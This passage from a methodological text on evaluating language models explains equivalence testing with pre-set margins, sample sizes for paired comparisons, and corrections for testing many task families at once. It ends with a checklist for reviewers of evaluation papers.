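Combining the two checkpoints' Wilson limits, as for the overall score, gives an interval of −12 to +60 points for the change. The data are compatible with a small decline, no change or a very large improvement, so the p-value of 0.37 doesn't show that the checkpoints are equally capable.

To support a claim of equality, the analyst needs an *equivalence margin*, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises choosing it before seeing the data and basing it on something concrete, such as a service agreement. The standard method uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference above the margin and one to rule out a difference below minus the margin. With a 5% error rate for each, both tests succeed when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies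 entirely between minus the margin and the margin.

Let m be the margin and S the standard error of the difference. The 90% interval extends 1.645 S on each side of the observed difference, which therefore has to be within m − 1.645 S of zero. If the models are truly equal, the observed difference is within 1.28 S of zero 80% of the time. For 80% power, m must therefore be about 2.93 S, and for two models run on the same items

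**n = 8.56 × disagreement rate / m²**

At the earlier disagreement rates, showing equivalence within 3 points takes about 570 formatting items or 1,900 judgement items, and more if the true difference isn't zero.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original, none of which had a numerical margin declared in advance. Two versions can also have equal scores even when many of their item results differ. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between models and their compressed versions. Accuracy was identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the two versions passed different items.

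For IFEval, Singh calculates that it takes 800 prompts to show equivalence within 2 points for a typical compressed model with 80% power. The formula gives each one-sided test an 80% chance of success, but both tests have to succeed, which happens only 60% of the time. Reaching 80% power takes about 1,100 prompts. With IFEval's 541 prompts, the smallest margin that can be tested at that power is about 2.9 points, even if the prompts are independent.

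Two scores can differ significantly and still be equivalent. *NOLLI* (2026) compares how well models solve puzzles in English and Korean, using an equivalence margin of 10 points. Four models did detectably better in one language, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, so all four met the equivalence criterion.

An analyst who has not set an equivalence margin in advance sometimes looks for the smallest one the data would support. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats such a margin as a limit on how large the effect could be, not as proof of equivalence. In one replication, the estimated effect was −0.08 standard deviations, but the data could rule out only effects of 0.43 or more. The paper calls this result inconclusive and reports the minimum detectable effect beside each such result so readers can judge whether the test was large enough.

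### Testing many families at once

Comparing two models separately on each of 20 task families creates 20 chances of a false positive. If the models are equally good on every family and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant difference at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Suppose an evaluator compares two models on ten families and gets p-values of 0.003, 0.0055, 0.014 and 0.04, with the other six above 0.05. The number of differences to report depends on the correction:

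| Method | Thresholds for the four smallest p-values | Significant families |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 for each | 4 |
| Bonferroni | 0.005 for each | 1 |
| Holm | 0.005, 0.0056, 0.0063, 0.0071 | 2 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 | 3 |

Bonferroni's method compares each p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. Holm's method starts with the smallest p-value, compares each one with 0.05 divided by the number of tests remaining, and stops at the first that misses its threshold. Both keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but Holm's is the better choice because it never finds fewer differences. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences to 5%, which suits a first search for families to examine further.

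The same problem arises when an analyst tests individual items. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after further training on 507 business tasks, computed a 95% interval for the change on each task, and found that 164 of the intervals excluded zero. If the training had changed nothing, about 25 would be expected to exclude zero by chance. Most of the 164 changes are therefore probably real, but an analyst can't tell which ones from the uncorrected intervals.

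A correction also raises the number of items needed. With Bonferroni's threshold for 20 families, detecting a given difference takes about 1.9 times as many items per family, so the paired formatting comparison would need about 980 items instead of 515. If the evaluator named one family as the main question before testing, that family needs no correction.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free Python library that computes Wilson intervals, runs paired tests, resamples by group and applies these corrections, using a table of item-by-item results. As an example, Chandrahas tested all 36 pairs of nine models using their published scores on 14,042 MMLU questions. After Holm's correction, three of the eight gaps between models ranked next to each other were not significant.

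All three were close to the threshold, with a corrected p-value of 0.065. Without the correction, the ordinary formula for two separate samples gives p-values of about 0.02 to 0.03. Only the overall scores were public, so Chandrahas could not use a paired test, which would probably have found some of these gaps significant.

### A checklist for reviewers

Anand's audit found that fewer than half of the papers comparing systems with a judge reported any measure of uncertainty, so a reviewer will often have to ask for the missing information. A well-reported evaluation meets these conditions:

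- The evaluators state whether the score describes only the tested items or also new ones, and which kinds of request the new ones would include.
- They count items and runs separately, since 1,000 results could come from 1,000 items or from 20 items run 50 times each.
- They give the number of constraint types, templates or source documents, and their intervals allow for the similarity of items within each.
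- They have compared the judge with human labels, report how many labels they used, and include the resulting uncertainty in the interval.
- They explain how they divided the items among families, and they chose the weights before seeing the results.
- They give the minimum detectable difference for every comparison, and an equivalence margin set in advance for every claim that two models are equally good.
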